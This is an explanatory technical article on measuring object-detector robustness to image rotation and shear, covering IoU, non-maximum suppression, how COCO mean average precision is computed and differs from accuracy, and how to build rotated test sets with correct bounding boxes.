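# Measuring how object detectors break under rotation and shear, and when mean average precision misleads

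## What an object detector does and what a geometric transformation changes

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking where each one is. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) summarizes it as the question "What objects are where?" Driver-assistance systems use it to pick out pedestrians, and robots use it to locate things to grasp. Since about 2014, most object detectors, the programs that do this task, have been neural networks that learn from photographs in which people have marked the objects by hand. Those photographs are mostly upright. When a photograph is rotated by 30 degrees or slanted, a detector that did well on the original will often miss objects that a person still spots easily. This loss is hard to measure, partly because transforming a photograph also changes the correct answer.

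### What comes out of a detector

For each object it reports, a detector returns a bounding box, a class label such as "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2018) defines the box as an axis-aligned rectangle that tightly bounds the object. "Axis-aligned" means that the box's sides are parallel to the edges of the image, so four numbers specify it. The confidence score ranks the boxes, but it isn't necessarily a probability, so boxes with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

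*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a family of fast detectors with a simple output. The default version turns each image into a table of at most 300 rows, each with six numbers: four for the box, one for the confidence and one for the class. Few photographs contain close to 300 labelled objects, so most rows are weak guesses with scores near zero.

Judging a box takes a measure of how well it coincides with another box, usually the one that a human annotator drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

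IoU = shared area / (area of A + area of B − shared area)

In a worked example from *VerifIoU* (2024), a predicted box of area 6 and a correct box of area 9 share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1 / (6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. For years, a detection usually counted as correct if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class was at least 0.5. Newer practice also applies stricter limits, up to 0.95. Enlarging the whole picture does not change the IoU, and *IoU Loss for 2D/3D Object Detection* (2019) attributes the measure's popularity partly to this property.

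Intersection over union (IoU) also helps to remove duplicate boxes. As Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code*, nothing in a conventional detector forces it to produce one box per object, so several boxes often cover the same object. Scoring rules count the best of them as correct and the rest as errors. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which works through each class separately. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains until it has processed them all.

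Non-maximum suppression (NMS) cannot distinguish a duplicate box from a box around a neighbouring object. Bodla and colleagues show a photograph of two horses, one behind the other, whose boxes overlap heavily and score 0.95 and 0.8. Ordinary NMS deletes the second horse's box. Their variant lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it, which raised average precision by 1 to 2 points on standard datasets.

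Rotation makes this hazard worse for long, thin objects. For example, if two boats, each 10 metres long and 2 metres wide, are moored side by side and lie level in the picture, their boxes touch but do not overlap, so the IoU is 0. If the picture is turned by 45 degrees, the tight upright box around each boat becomes a square with sides of about 8.5 metres, and the two squares have an IoU of 0.53. The detectors that Bodla and colleagues tested used a deletion limit of 0.3, at which NMS would remove one boat's box even if the network had found both boats perfectly.

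Most detectors built on convolutional networks still relied on non-maximum suppression (NMS) in mid-2026, according to Jocher and colleagues. Some newer detectors avoid it. YOLO26 has a default output trained to give one box per object without NMS, and an optional output that uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. Two tests of the same model can therefore treat crowded, tilted objects differently, which is a good reason to record which output each test used.

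A deployed system cannot act on 300 guesses, so its builders choose an operating threshold and ignore every box with a lower confidence. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, study an aircraft landing aid that takes the detector's highest-confidence runway box, provided its confidence is at least 0.25. The system then passes the runway's four corner points to a geometric solver that computes the aircraft's position. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also discards more real runways. The system ignores a runway detected at 0.24 just as if the detector had missed it, although a score computed from the full ranking of boxes would be quite different in the two cases.

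### Rotation and shear

Both transformations move every point of an image by a simple rule. Measure a point's position (x, y) from the centre of the image. Rotation by an angle θ and horizontal shear by a factor k then multiply that position by these matrices:

$$R(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad S(k)=\begin{pmatrix}1 & k\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

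Rotation by θ sends (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Horizontal shear sends it to (x + ky, y), and vertical shear sends it to (x, y + kx). Horizontal shear slides each row of the picture sideways in proportion to its y-coordinate, the way a printer slants upright type. In image files the y-axis usually points down, so a positive θ turns the picture clockwise on the screen, which often causes sign errors.

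Both matrices have determinant 1, so they preserve area. Rotation also preserves lengths and angles, so a rotated car keeps its shape. Shear does not, and at k = 0.5 it turns the right angles of a window frame into angles of about 63 and 117 degrees.

Rotation is common wherever a camera can roll. For airliners on approach, Theau and Ducoffe associate roll of up to 5 degrees with crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence, and 20 to 30 degrees with severe wind shear or evasive manoeuvres. Drone and satellite cameras point straight down, so ships and parked cars appear at every heading. Hand-held snapshots are routinely tilted by a few degrees.

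Phones are a less obvious source of rotation. Many cameras store a portrait shot sideways, with a tag in the file that records how to turn it for display, but Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, found that software often ignores the tag. In one archive of holiday photographs, 40 of the 155 pictures that display as portrait were stored sideways. In a widely used 3D benchmark, the original camera files label all 34 sideways photographs as upright. Shi and Gong tested models that reconstruct 3D scenes, not detectors, and found that four of the models' five official image loaders skip the tag. A detector whose loading code does the same would receive an image turned by 90 degrees, even though the user's photo viewer showed it upright.

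Pure shear is rarer. A camera that reads out its sensor row by row produces something close to it when panning quickly, which makes lamp posts lean. Slanted views combine shear with other changes. A road sign seen from the side at some distance looks squeezed and sheared, and at close range perspective also makes its parallel edges visibly converge. Researchers have also tested shear less. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) rotate, resize and move objects inside photographs but do not shear them, and Theau and Ducoffe vary only roll and contrast.

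It also matters whether the whole scene rotates or only one object. When the camera rolls, the whole scene rotates in the image, so a person still stands at the usual angle to the ground. When a chair falls over, its angle to the rest of the room changes. Zlotnikov and colleagues imitate the second situation by cutting a single object out of a photograph, rotating it, and filling the hole with generated background.

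### The label stays, the box moves

An image classifier returns a label for the picture as a whole. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a quarter turn, so anyone who wants to test a classifier on rotated images can turn the images and reuse the old labels. (There are oddities, such as a 6 that becomes a 9.)

An object detector has to locate each object, and rotating the image changes the correct location. A quarter turn moves the box and swaps its width and height, so a box 200 pixels wide and 60 tall becomes 60 wide and 200 tall. At angles between quarter turns, the old box doesn't contain enough information to determine the new one. For example, a ball and a square picture frame can fill identical boxes. When the photograph is turned by 45 degrees, the ball's tight upright box keeps its size, while the picture frame's box doubles in area. The original boxes alone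 can't be used to tell which object needs the larger new box.

A function f is *invariant* to a transformation T if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, f(T(x)) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if its output transforms along with the input, f(T(x)) = T(f(x)). A classifier should be invariant. Manfredi and Wang (2020) point out in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* that a detector needs equivariance, and that ideally, when an image shifts sideways, its predictions shift by the same amount and otherwise stay the same. More exactly, a good detector's class labels and confidence scores should be invariant and its boxes equivariant.

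Detectors that return only upright boxes cannot quite meet this ideal under rotation and shear. Rotating an upright rectangle by 30 degrees produces a tilted rectangle, which an ordinary detector cannot return. At best, it can return the tight upright box around the object in its new position. Rotation and shear preserve the IoU of any two regions that move with the image, and the IoU can change only when the regions are redrawn as upright boxes. Detectors for aerial photographs and for text in street scenes often return oriented boxes, with a fifth number for the angle, because upright boxes around slanted objects overlap too much.

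Real detectors fall short of equivariance even for much gentler changes. Manfredi and Wang placed photographs on a slightly larger black canvas, shifted each by up to one pixel right or down without cropping it, and ran three detectors on every version. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 differed by 5.1 to 8.1 points out of 100 between the best and worst choice of shift for each photograph. This gap is a bound rather than a typical loss, since no real camera would produce the worst shift every time, and the ordinary score lay about halfway between the two extremes. Still, the gap was comparable to the differences in score between the three detectors.

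### COCO and its upright photographs

Most of the numbers in this field come from one image collection, COCO (Common Objects in Context). For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs from Flickr. They searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid portraits of single objects, and the images average 7.7 labelled objects each. Paid workers traced the outline of each object, which took about 22 hours per thousand outlines. These outlines matter for rotation because anyone can rotate an outline and draw a new tight box around it.

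COCO's original list had 91 categories, and 80 of them are in the released labels. The current split has 118,287 photographs for training and 5,000 for validation, and most papers test on the validation set. Zou and colleagues call COCO the de facto standard for object detection, and developers still report progress on it. The five sizes of YOLO26 score from 40.9 to 57.5 in mean average precision (mAP), a number from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector ranks correct boxes above wrong ones. The largest model in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to pass 60.

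People take most photographs standing up and holding the camera level, which Manfredi and Wang call photographer's bias. The sky is usually at the top of the frame and the sofa on the floor, so a network can use an object's position as a clue to what it is. However, COCO also contains tilted images and images with no clear "up", as Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox found when they used it to train a network to predict image orientation in *Image Orientation Estimation with Convolutional Networks*. They left those images in the training data but selected 1,030 upright validation images for the test.

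The common orientation is strong enough for a network to learn it accurately. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks on COCO photographs rotated by random angles over the full circle. The best one recovered the angle on the same 1,030 images with an average error of 3.76 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks that rotates with the image and reveals the angle, so Woehrer re-compressed each image after rotating it. The remaining cues come from the scene. A detector trained on the same photographs could have learned these cues too, and a standard COCO score gives almost no information about how well it works without them.

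### What "robust" can mean

People who call a detector robust to rotation may mean any of three properties, and a detector can have one without the others.

People who call a detector robust to rotation may mean that it scores high on rotated images, or that it has high retention, the share of its clean score (the score on the unmodified test set) that it keeps. If detector A scores 55 on ordinary photographs and 33 on rotated ones, and detector B scores 40 and 28, then A is better on rotated images, which is what matters to most buyers. But A keeps only 60% of its clean score and B keeps 70%, so a paper that ranks models by retention would put B first.

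Neither figure shows whether the system in the field still finds the objects, which depends on the operating threshold and on what the system does with the boxes. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran five detectors on COCO photographs with one object rotated and the threshold fixed at 0.25. Averaged over the detectors and rotation levels, the score on the rotated objects was 57% of its clean value. The number of missed objects per image rose by 93.5%, and the detectors returned 30.2% fewer boxes. The rise in misses may be less serious than it sounds, depending on the starting point. A detector that had missed 20 objects in 100 would now miss about 39. An operator would still want to know the rise in misses, which can't be calculated from the 57%.

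Theau and Ducoffe score the whole landing aid. An image "survives" if the computed position of the aircraft is within 1,000 metres of the true one, and a runway that the detector misses counts as an error of 5,000 metres. For each image, they use a search algorithm to look for the most damaging roll angle. On approaches closer than about 2,600 metres, allowing roll of around 15 degrees cut survival to below 10%. Farther out, it took around 30 degrees. These are worst cases on 100 images, so an average flight would do better. The measure also mixes the detector's errors with the solver's, since a small error in a corner point can cause a large error in the computed position even when the box around the runway is good.

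## How mean average precision is computed, and how it differs from classification accuracy

On COCO, mean average precision (mAP) is the average of 800 scores, one for each of the 80 classes at each of ten IoU thresholds, and each score summarizes a whole ranked list of detections. Classification accuracy is simply the share of test images that a model labels correctly. The largest YOLO26 model's mAP of 57.5 doesn't mean that it finds 57.5% of the objects, or that 57.5% of its boxes are right. Someone who reads a fall in mAP on rotated images as a fall in accuracy will often misjudge what went wrong, or how badly.

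### Matching detections to objects

COCO scores come from a program that Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote in 2015, which other scoring tools copy or imitate. The program handles one image, one class and one IoU threshold at a time. It goes through the detections of that class from the highest confidence score to the lowest. It matches each detection to the labelled object it overlaps most, considering only objects that are still unmatched and whose IoU with the detection reaches the threshold. A matched detection is a true positive, an unmatched detection is a false positive (a false alarm), and an unmatched object is a false negative (a miss).

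Detections are matched to objects in order of confidence, so a loose box at 0.9 can be matched to an object first and leave a much tighter box at 0.8 to count as a false alarm. *Evaluation*, the manual for the hotcoco scoring library, points out that matching also stays within a class, so average precision (AP) can't show which classes a detector confuses. If the detector draws a perfect box around a dog and calls it a cat, the result is a miss for dogs and a false alarm for cats. Where annotators marked a crowd as a single region, the library ignores unmatched detections that fall on it, so they count neither for nor against the detector.

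### A worked example

After matching, the program pools the detections of one class from all images and sorts them by confidence into a single list. From here on it makes no difference which image a detection came from. Suppose that the whole test set contains five objects of the class and that the detector returns seven detections:

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
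|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.80 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.20 | right | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.10 | wrong | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the five objects found so far. Each row shows the precision and recall a user would get by setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so the table covers every possible threshold.

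Plotting precision against recall gives a jagged curve, because precision drops at each false alarm and recovers at the next right detection. To remove the wiggles, the program replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the smoothed curve:

$$p_{\text{smooth}}(r)=\max_{r'\ge r}\,p(r'),\qquad \text{AP}=\int_0^1 p_{\text{smooth}}(r)\,dr$$

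In the example, the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 from there to 0.6, 0.667 from there to 0.8, and 0 beyond that because the detector never finds the fifth object. The area under this curve is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.683. Each object the detector finds adds one fifth of the smoothed precision at the point where it was found, and a missed object adds nothing.

COCO's program approximates the area under the smoothed curve by averaging the curve's precision at 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1). Here the first 41 values are 1, the next 20 are 0.75, the next 20 are 0.667 and the last 20 are 0, which gives 0.686. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) notes that the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, used only 11 recall levels. With 11 levels the same seven detections score 0.712, so a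 clean score under one convention and a rotated score under another don't give a meaningful retention.

The area depends heavily on where false alarms rank. If the one at rank 3 moves to the top of the list, the order becomes wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The detector still finds the same four objects and makes the same three mistakes, but the smoothed precision never rises above 0.75 and the area falls from 0.683 to 0.583. Smoothing reduces the drop, since the unsmoothed precisions would average 0.517.

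The false alarm at rank 7 doesn't lower the AP because it ranks below the last correct detection, so it doesn't affect the precision at any correct detection. A thousand more false alarms below it would still leave the AP at 0.683. For the same reason, most of the low-confidence detections in YOLO26's 300-row table have little effect on AP, although a low-confidence detection in one photograph can still outrank a correct detection in another.

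Deleting weak detections before scoring is a mistake, however. With an operating threshold of 0.25, the example loses ranks 6 and 7, recall stops at 0.6 and the AP drops to 0.55. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) measured this effect in *LVIS* on their own dataset of COCO photographs, labelled with more than 1,000 classes. Keeping all detections instead of only those above 0.05 raised one network's AP from 15.7 to 20.9, with no retraining. A tester whose software applies a minimum confidence by default could easily mistake part of such a difference for a property of the detector.

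Very different lists of detections can have the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues describe three hypothetical detectors that all score 0.5. One finds half of the objects and makes no false detections, another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each, and the third falls in between. So when a detector's AP halves on rotated images, the drop alone doesn't show whether the detector now misses half of the objects or produces extra boxes.

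### Averaging over thresholds and classes

The program repeats the matching and the area calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. AP50 and AP75 are the results at 0.50 and 0.75 alone. Suppose the example's rank 2 detection has an IoU of 0.72 with its object and the other right boxes fit almost perfectly. At thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70, the detection is right and the AP is 0.683. From 0.75 upward, it is wrong and its object also counts as a miss. The detections in rank order are then right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, and the AP falls to 0.40. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.542.

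One box that fits slightly too loosely has therefore lowered AP75 to about three fifths of AP50. Errors in the labels of a transformed test set could cause this drop as easily as errors by the detector. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) criticizes AP because, at any single threshold, a perfect box counts the same as one that barely passes. Averaging over ten thresholds only roughly corrects for this.

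The last step is to average over the classes with equal weight. Some tools report the result as a fraction, such as 0.542, and others, such as the widely used detection library Detectron2, report the same score as 54.2. Dollár and Lin's program leaves a class out of the average if the test set contains no object of that class, so false detections of that class don't lower the score. This rarely matters on the full COCO validation set, but it does when a tester splits the 5,000 images among, say, 12 rotation angles, because the rarest classes will be absent at some angles and the 12 scores will then be averages over different sets of classes.

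The COCO program also counts at most 100 detections per image in each class. Detectors usually apply a stricter limit first, keeping only the 100 or 300 most confident detections per image across all classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) shows that this shared limit undermines the idea of scoring each class separately. In its toy example, a detector can return only two boxes for an image and has three candidates: two boxes of class A that are certain to be correct, and one of class B with an 80% chance of being correct. If it returns both class A boxes, the APs are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. If it replaces one of them with the class B box, the expected APs are 0.5 and 0.8, and their mean rises to 0.65, even though the detector has left out a box that was certain to be correct.

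The same thing happens on real data with many classes. When Dave and colleagues raised the limit on LVIS from 300 to 10,000 detections per image, AP rose from 22.6 to 26.1, and AP for rare classes rose from 12.6 to 19.8, because boxes of common classes had been crowding out correct boxes of rare ones. On COCO, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 only raised AP from 37.4 to 37.5. A tester can therefore probably ignore the limit on rotated COCO images, but not on rotated LVIS images. Instead of a per-image limit, Dave and colleagues recommend keeping the top 10,000 detections per class over the whole dataset.

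Dave and colleagues also point out that, because the program ranks each class separately, a detector can have an excellent mAP even if its banana boxes all score above 0.5 and its person boxes all score below 0.5. Such a detector would be awkward to use because no single operating threshold would suit both classes. They propose a variant of mAP that pools all classes into one ranking. When they recalibrated one detector's confidence scores class by class, its score on this variant rose from 27.8 to 29.5.

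### How accuracy differs

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes object detection as classification at the level of objects, and both AP and classification accuracy start from counts of right and wrong answers. But AP differs from accuracy in what it counts and in how the answers affect each other.

A classifier gives one answer per image, so it is easy to count how many it got right. For a detector, that count is unclear because an image contains an enormous number of places with no object, and nobody has labelled them. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) rejects accuracy as a detection score because true negatives, the places where the detector correctly reports nothing, are ambiguous. AP doesn't use true negatives because neither precision nor recall does.

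Accuracy is an average over images, and the result on one image doesn't affect the result on any other. Its standard error is therefore simple to calculate, and is about 0.6 percentage points at 80% accuracy on 5,000 images. AP is instead computed by ranking all detections of a class across the test set by confidence. If the detector wrongly reports a chair in a tilted photograph, that error lowers the precision at every correct chair detection ranked below it, including those in other photographs. Per-image AP scores therefore don't average to the AP of the whole test set, and a tester who wants an error bar has to resample the images and recompute AP each time.

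Random guessing also scores differently on the two metrics. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 10% when the images are upside down, it is doing no better than chance, even though it has retained 12.5% of its original score. A detector that places boxes at random scores close to zero, because few random boxes overlap an object by half. Retaining 50% of the original score is therefore a bigger loss for the classifier than for the detector. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, it goes from 70 points above chance to 30.

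AP also depends on how common the objects are. Suppose a detector finds 80 dogs in a set of photographs and raises 20 false alarms, for a precision of 0.80. Adding photographs without dogs might bring another 20 false alarms and lower the precision to 0.67, even though the detector finds dogs as well as before. When Gupta and colleagues raised the number of COCO validation images without the object from 50 to 5,000 per class, keeping the detections fixed, AP fell by about 2 points. Rotation can also reduce the number of objects relative to false alarms, because turning a photograph inside a fixed frame pushes some objects out at the corners while the detector can still raise false alarms anywhere in the picture.

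*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, makes AP the default choice for object detection among scores that cover many confidence thresholds. But it advises against using AP to compare datasets, because precision depends on how common the objects are, and against using it where performance on single images matters. Comparing AP on a test set with AP on a rotated copy is reasonable as long as both contain the same objects. Comparing retention on COCO with retention on a set of drone photographs is much less reliable.

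A detection counts as correct only if its class and location are both right, and it contributes fully to mean average precision only if it also ranks above the false alarms, so small losses compound. If rotation spoils the class label of 10% of the detections that used to be right, and independently spoils the box of 10%, then 81% remain correct, before any damage to the ranking. A classifier that loses 10% of its correct labels keeps 90%. Some of the extra loss that detectors show on transformed images may come from this arithmetic and not from any special weakness in the networks.

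### The price of one confident mistake

A misclassified image lowers accuracy by the same amount whatever the classifier's confidence, but the effect of a false alarm on average precision (AP) depends on where its confidence ranks among the detections. Adding a false alarm with a confidence of 0.99 to the seven detections in the worked example lowers the AP from 0.683 to 0.501. The same false alarm with a confidence of 0.05 would leave the AP at 0.683.

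If the false alarm overlaps no object, it is wrong at every IoU threshold. If the five objects also belong to one of COCO's 80 classes, the 0.182 loss in that class's AP lowers mAP by about 0.23 points. One misclassified image among 5,000 lowers accuracy by 0.02 points, less than a tenth as much.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between mAP and accuracy, since most of the gap comes from the small size of the class. A fairer comparison uses five dogs and five cats, each in its own photograph. A classifier that calls one dog a cat has an accuracy of 90%. Suppose a detector finds all ten animals with perfect boxes but labels one dog a cat, with more confidence than it has in any real cat. It has found four of the five dogs, so its AP for dogs is 0.80. The false cat at the top of the list holds the interpolated precision at 5/6, so its AP for cats is 0.83. The mAP is therefore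 0.817, so the same mistake lowers the detector's score by 18 points and the classifier's by 10. If the detector had ranked the false cat last, its score would also have fallen by 10 points.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a general version of this for binary classifiers. When a wrong item is ranked directly above a right one, swapping them raises the area under the precision-recall curve, and the increase is larger for pairs with higher scores. The theorem doesn't cover missed objects or smoothing, but the worked example follows the same pattern. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 adds 0.050 to the AP, while swapping ranks 5 and 6 adds 0.037.

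Whether AP's emphasis on the top of the ranked list suits a user depends on which errors are most harmful. McDermott and colleagues argue that when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm, a score should give more weight to mistakes far down the list, because that is where the hard objects are. For example, a pedestrian detector on a tilted camera might find one person with a confidence of only 0.2, ranked below many false alarms. The operator should worry most about that person, but AP gives them the least weight of all the people detected.

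### Why rare classes give unstable scores

COCO's 2017 validation set has nine objects in the "toaster" class, according to Oksuz and colleagues (2018), so each toaster accounts for a ninth of the class's recall. A detector that finds all nine with no false positives has an AP of 1.00, and if it misses one after a rotation, its AP falls to 0.89. The toaster class counts as much toward mAP as "person", which accounts for 30% of COCO's labelled objects according to Gupta and colleagues. Missing one toaster therefore lowers mAP by about 0.14 points, while missing one person barely changes it.

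Gupta and colleagues measured the resulting instability on LVIS by running one fixed network on 30 random subsets of 5,000 test images and scoring the outlines it drew, not its boxes. AP was 30.1 ± 0.28 for frequent classes (those in more than 100 training images) and 11.5 ± 1.71 for rare classes (those in 1 to 10 training images). The spread is about 1% of the score for frequent classes and 15% for rare ones. These are averages over groups of classes, so the score for a single rare class would vary even more. Averaging over all classes hides much of the noise, and the overall AP varied by only ±0.51. For this reason, the organizers of the LVIS challenge report only the overall score and not the scores of separate classes.

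Retraining the network also adds noise to its scores. Over five training runs, a variant trained more often on images with rare classes scored 13.4 ± 0.80 on the rare classes and 27.1 ± 0.07 on the frequent ones. If a rare class seems to lose two points under rotation, the drop could easily be a difference between two training runs.

Small test sets also push AP upward. The fixed network's overall AP averaged 24.8 on subsets of 5,000 images, 22.1 on subsets of 10,000, and 18.4 on the full 20,000. Part of the fall comes from the larger sets containing more rare classes, but AP also fell within the rare and frequent groups, and Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated classifiers. The effect can arise, for example, when a class has a single object, because its AP is then 1 divided by the rank of the detection that finds the object. If that detection ranks first half the time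 and third the other half, AP averages 0.67, whereas a constant rank of 2, which is the same average rank, would give 0.50.

When evaluators rotate only a sample of the images to save computing time, dividing the sample's score by the clean score of the full set can inflate the retention. With the LVIS figures, a detector that lost nothing to rotation would appear to keep 135% of its clean score. Scoring the clean and rotated versions of the same images avoids this. It also cancels some of the random variation, because an object that is hard to find when upright tends to be hard to find when tilted.

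AP is much more stable on COCO than on LVIS. Gupta and colleagues found that the AP of well-sampled COCO classes, such as cats and dining tables, is already stable at 5,000 images, and that the overall score barely differs between COCO's validation and test sets. But small differences between detectors may not be reliable, even when the score is averaged over many classes. On the full LVIS test set, two networks scored 20.0 and 20.5. When Gupta and colleagues compared them class by class, a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 1.015 points.

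## Building a rotated or sheared test set with correct boxes

Rotated and sheared photographs need new boxes, and the usual code for computing them makes them too large. If every object in the test set were a ball, a detector that boxed each ball perfectly would score a mean average precision (mAP) of only 0.3 on photographs turned by 20°, entirely because of the oversized labels. Choices about corners and resampling usually have a smaller effect, but they can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to orientation.

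### What to transform, and by how much

Rotating a single object takes more work than rotating the whole photograph, which takes one matrix. Zlotnikov and colleagues cut the object out and paste it back at one of four angles. They use an object only if its box covers less than a quarter of the image and if, at all four angles, it stays inside the frame and clear of every other labelled object. Of 4,952 photographs, 1,582 contained such an object. A set like this over-represents isolated objects away from the edges, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on the whole of COCO.

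Pasting also leaves a seam that a detector might react to. When Zlotnikov and colleagues move objects onto new backgrounds, they shave about a pixel off the outline, soften the edge, adjust the brightness by up to 15% and blur the object slightly. The obvious control for this is to paste a cut-out object back unturned. Their experiment with shifted objects comes close, because those objects went through the same cutting and filling. Detectors kept 94% of their clean AP50 on average with shifted objects and 57% with rotated ones, so seams probably explain only a small part of the rotation loss.

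After rotating one object, a tester can score the detector on that object alone or on every object in the image. COCO images contain more than seven objects on average, so scoring all of them dilutes the effect of rotating one. Zlotnikov and colleagues recommend the single-object score for finding causes and the full-image score for estimating what a user would notice.

The test angles should match the tilts expected from the cameras. In *Robustizing Object Detection Networks Using Augmented Feature Pooling*, Shibata, Tanaka and Okutomi (2022) built COCO-Rot by rotating each COCO photograph by a random angle from the full circle. Only about one photograph in twelve is then within 15° of upright, so the average score mostly reflects tilts that a hand-held camera rarely produces. In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) rotated COCO's validation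 set by 0° to 40° and scored it in steps of 10°, which suits tilted cameras better. *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, a demonstration for the robustness-testing toolkit NRTK, uses steps of 45°. These steps skip small tilts and alternate between quarter turns, where new boxes are exact, and diagonal angles, where they tend to be worst.

A fixed list of angles, such as 5°, 10°, 20°, 30°, 45°, 90° and 180° in both directions, is enough for most tests. Applying every angle to every image takes more computing time than giving each image one random angle, but every angle is then scored on the same objects, except those that leave the frame.

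If the angles are random, the tester has to save them. Iglovikov (2026) explains in *AlbumentationsX*, a paper on an image-transformation library, that a fixed random seed reproduces the same choices only if the images arrive in the same order, so the library also accepts a separate seed for each image. A simpler method is to write the transformed images to disk once, without lossy compression, and run every detector on the same files.

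Some software takes shear as a factor k and some as an angle φ, where k = tan φ. A factor of 0.2 corresponds to 11.3° and a factor of 0.5 to 26.6°. Passing 0.5 to a function that expects degrees leaves the image almost unchanged, so the detector will look robust to shear even if it isn't.

### Corners and objects at the edge

A tilted rectangle doesn't fit inside an upright frame of the same size. For a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels turned by 30°, the options work out as follows:

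| Treatment | Canvas | Share of the photograph kept | Blank share of the canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original frame | 640 × 480 | 83% | 17% |
| Enlarge the canvas until everything fits | 794 × 736 | 100% | 47% |
| Shrink the photograph to fit the original frame | 640 × 480 | 100%, at 65% of its size | 57% |
| Crop to the largest upright rectangle without blank areas | 480 × 277 | 43% | 0% |

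Common software supports all four. In the popular library Albumentations, *Rotate* keeps the frame and fills the corners with black by default. Albumentations also has an option that enlarges the canvas for general affine transformations, and its *SafeRotate* scales the picture to fit. Hugging Face's *rotation utils* contains a formula for the largest rectangle with no blank areas.

Keeping the original frame removes objects near the corners. Enlarging the canvas keeps every object, but most detectors resize their input to a fixed size. When a canvas 794 pixels wide is resized to 640, every object shrinks to 81% of its length. Smaller objects are harder to detect even when upright, and in tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, shrunken objects scored about a fifth lower than the originals. A tester who enlarges the canvas should therefore shrink the upright photographs by the same factor before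 computing the clean score.

The resizing must also scale width and height by the same factor. The rotation code in Kathuria's widely copied tutorial, *Data Augmentation for Bounding Boxes*, enlarges the canvas and then squeezes it back to the original width and height. At 30°, this shrinks the example photograph to 81% horizontally but 65% vertically, so the image is stretched as well as rotated, and wheels become ovals. Its shear code has the same flaw. At k = 0.5, it widens the canvas from 640 to 880 pixels and then squeezes only the width back, which makes everything 27% narrower.

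Filling the corners with a mirror image of the photograph looks more natural than black, but it creates copies of objects that have no labels. If a detector finds a mirrored dog, the detection counts as a false positive. A plain colour is safer, though plain corners still differ from anything in an ordinary photograph, and their size changes with the angle. One way to remove that difference is to blank out everything outside the largest centred circle that fits in the frame, in both the upright and the rotated photographs. The same content then stays visible at every angle, but the mask removes about 41% of a 640 × 480 picture.

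A test set needs a rule for objects that the transform pushes partly out of the image. Kathuria drops a box if less than 25% of its area remains in the image. However, a box can overlap the image when the object does not. In Iglovikov's example, a 30° rotation and a sideways shift push a mug entirely out of the image, but a narrow strip of its box remains inside. If the test set kept that strip as a label, every detector would miss it. Iglovikov's library avoids this by transforming the mug's mask together with its box and deleting both when the mask is empty.

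A better procedure is to rotate the mask, crop it to the image frame, and draw the box around what remains. Objects with only a sliver left can be given COCO's crowd flag so that the scoring program ignores them. Deleting their labels would be worse, because detecting the visible part would then count as a false positive. The score on the original images should leave out the same objects.

### Blur from resampling

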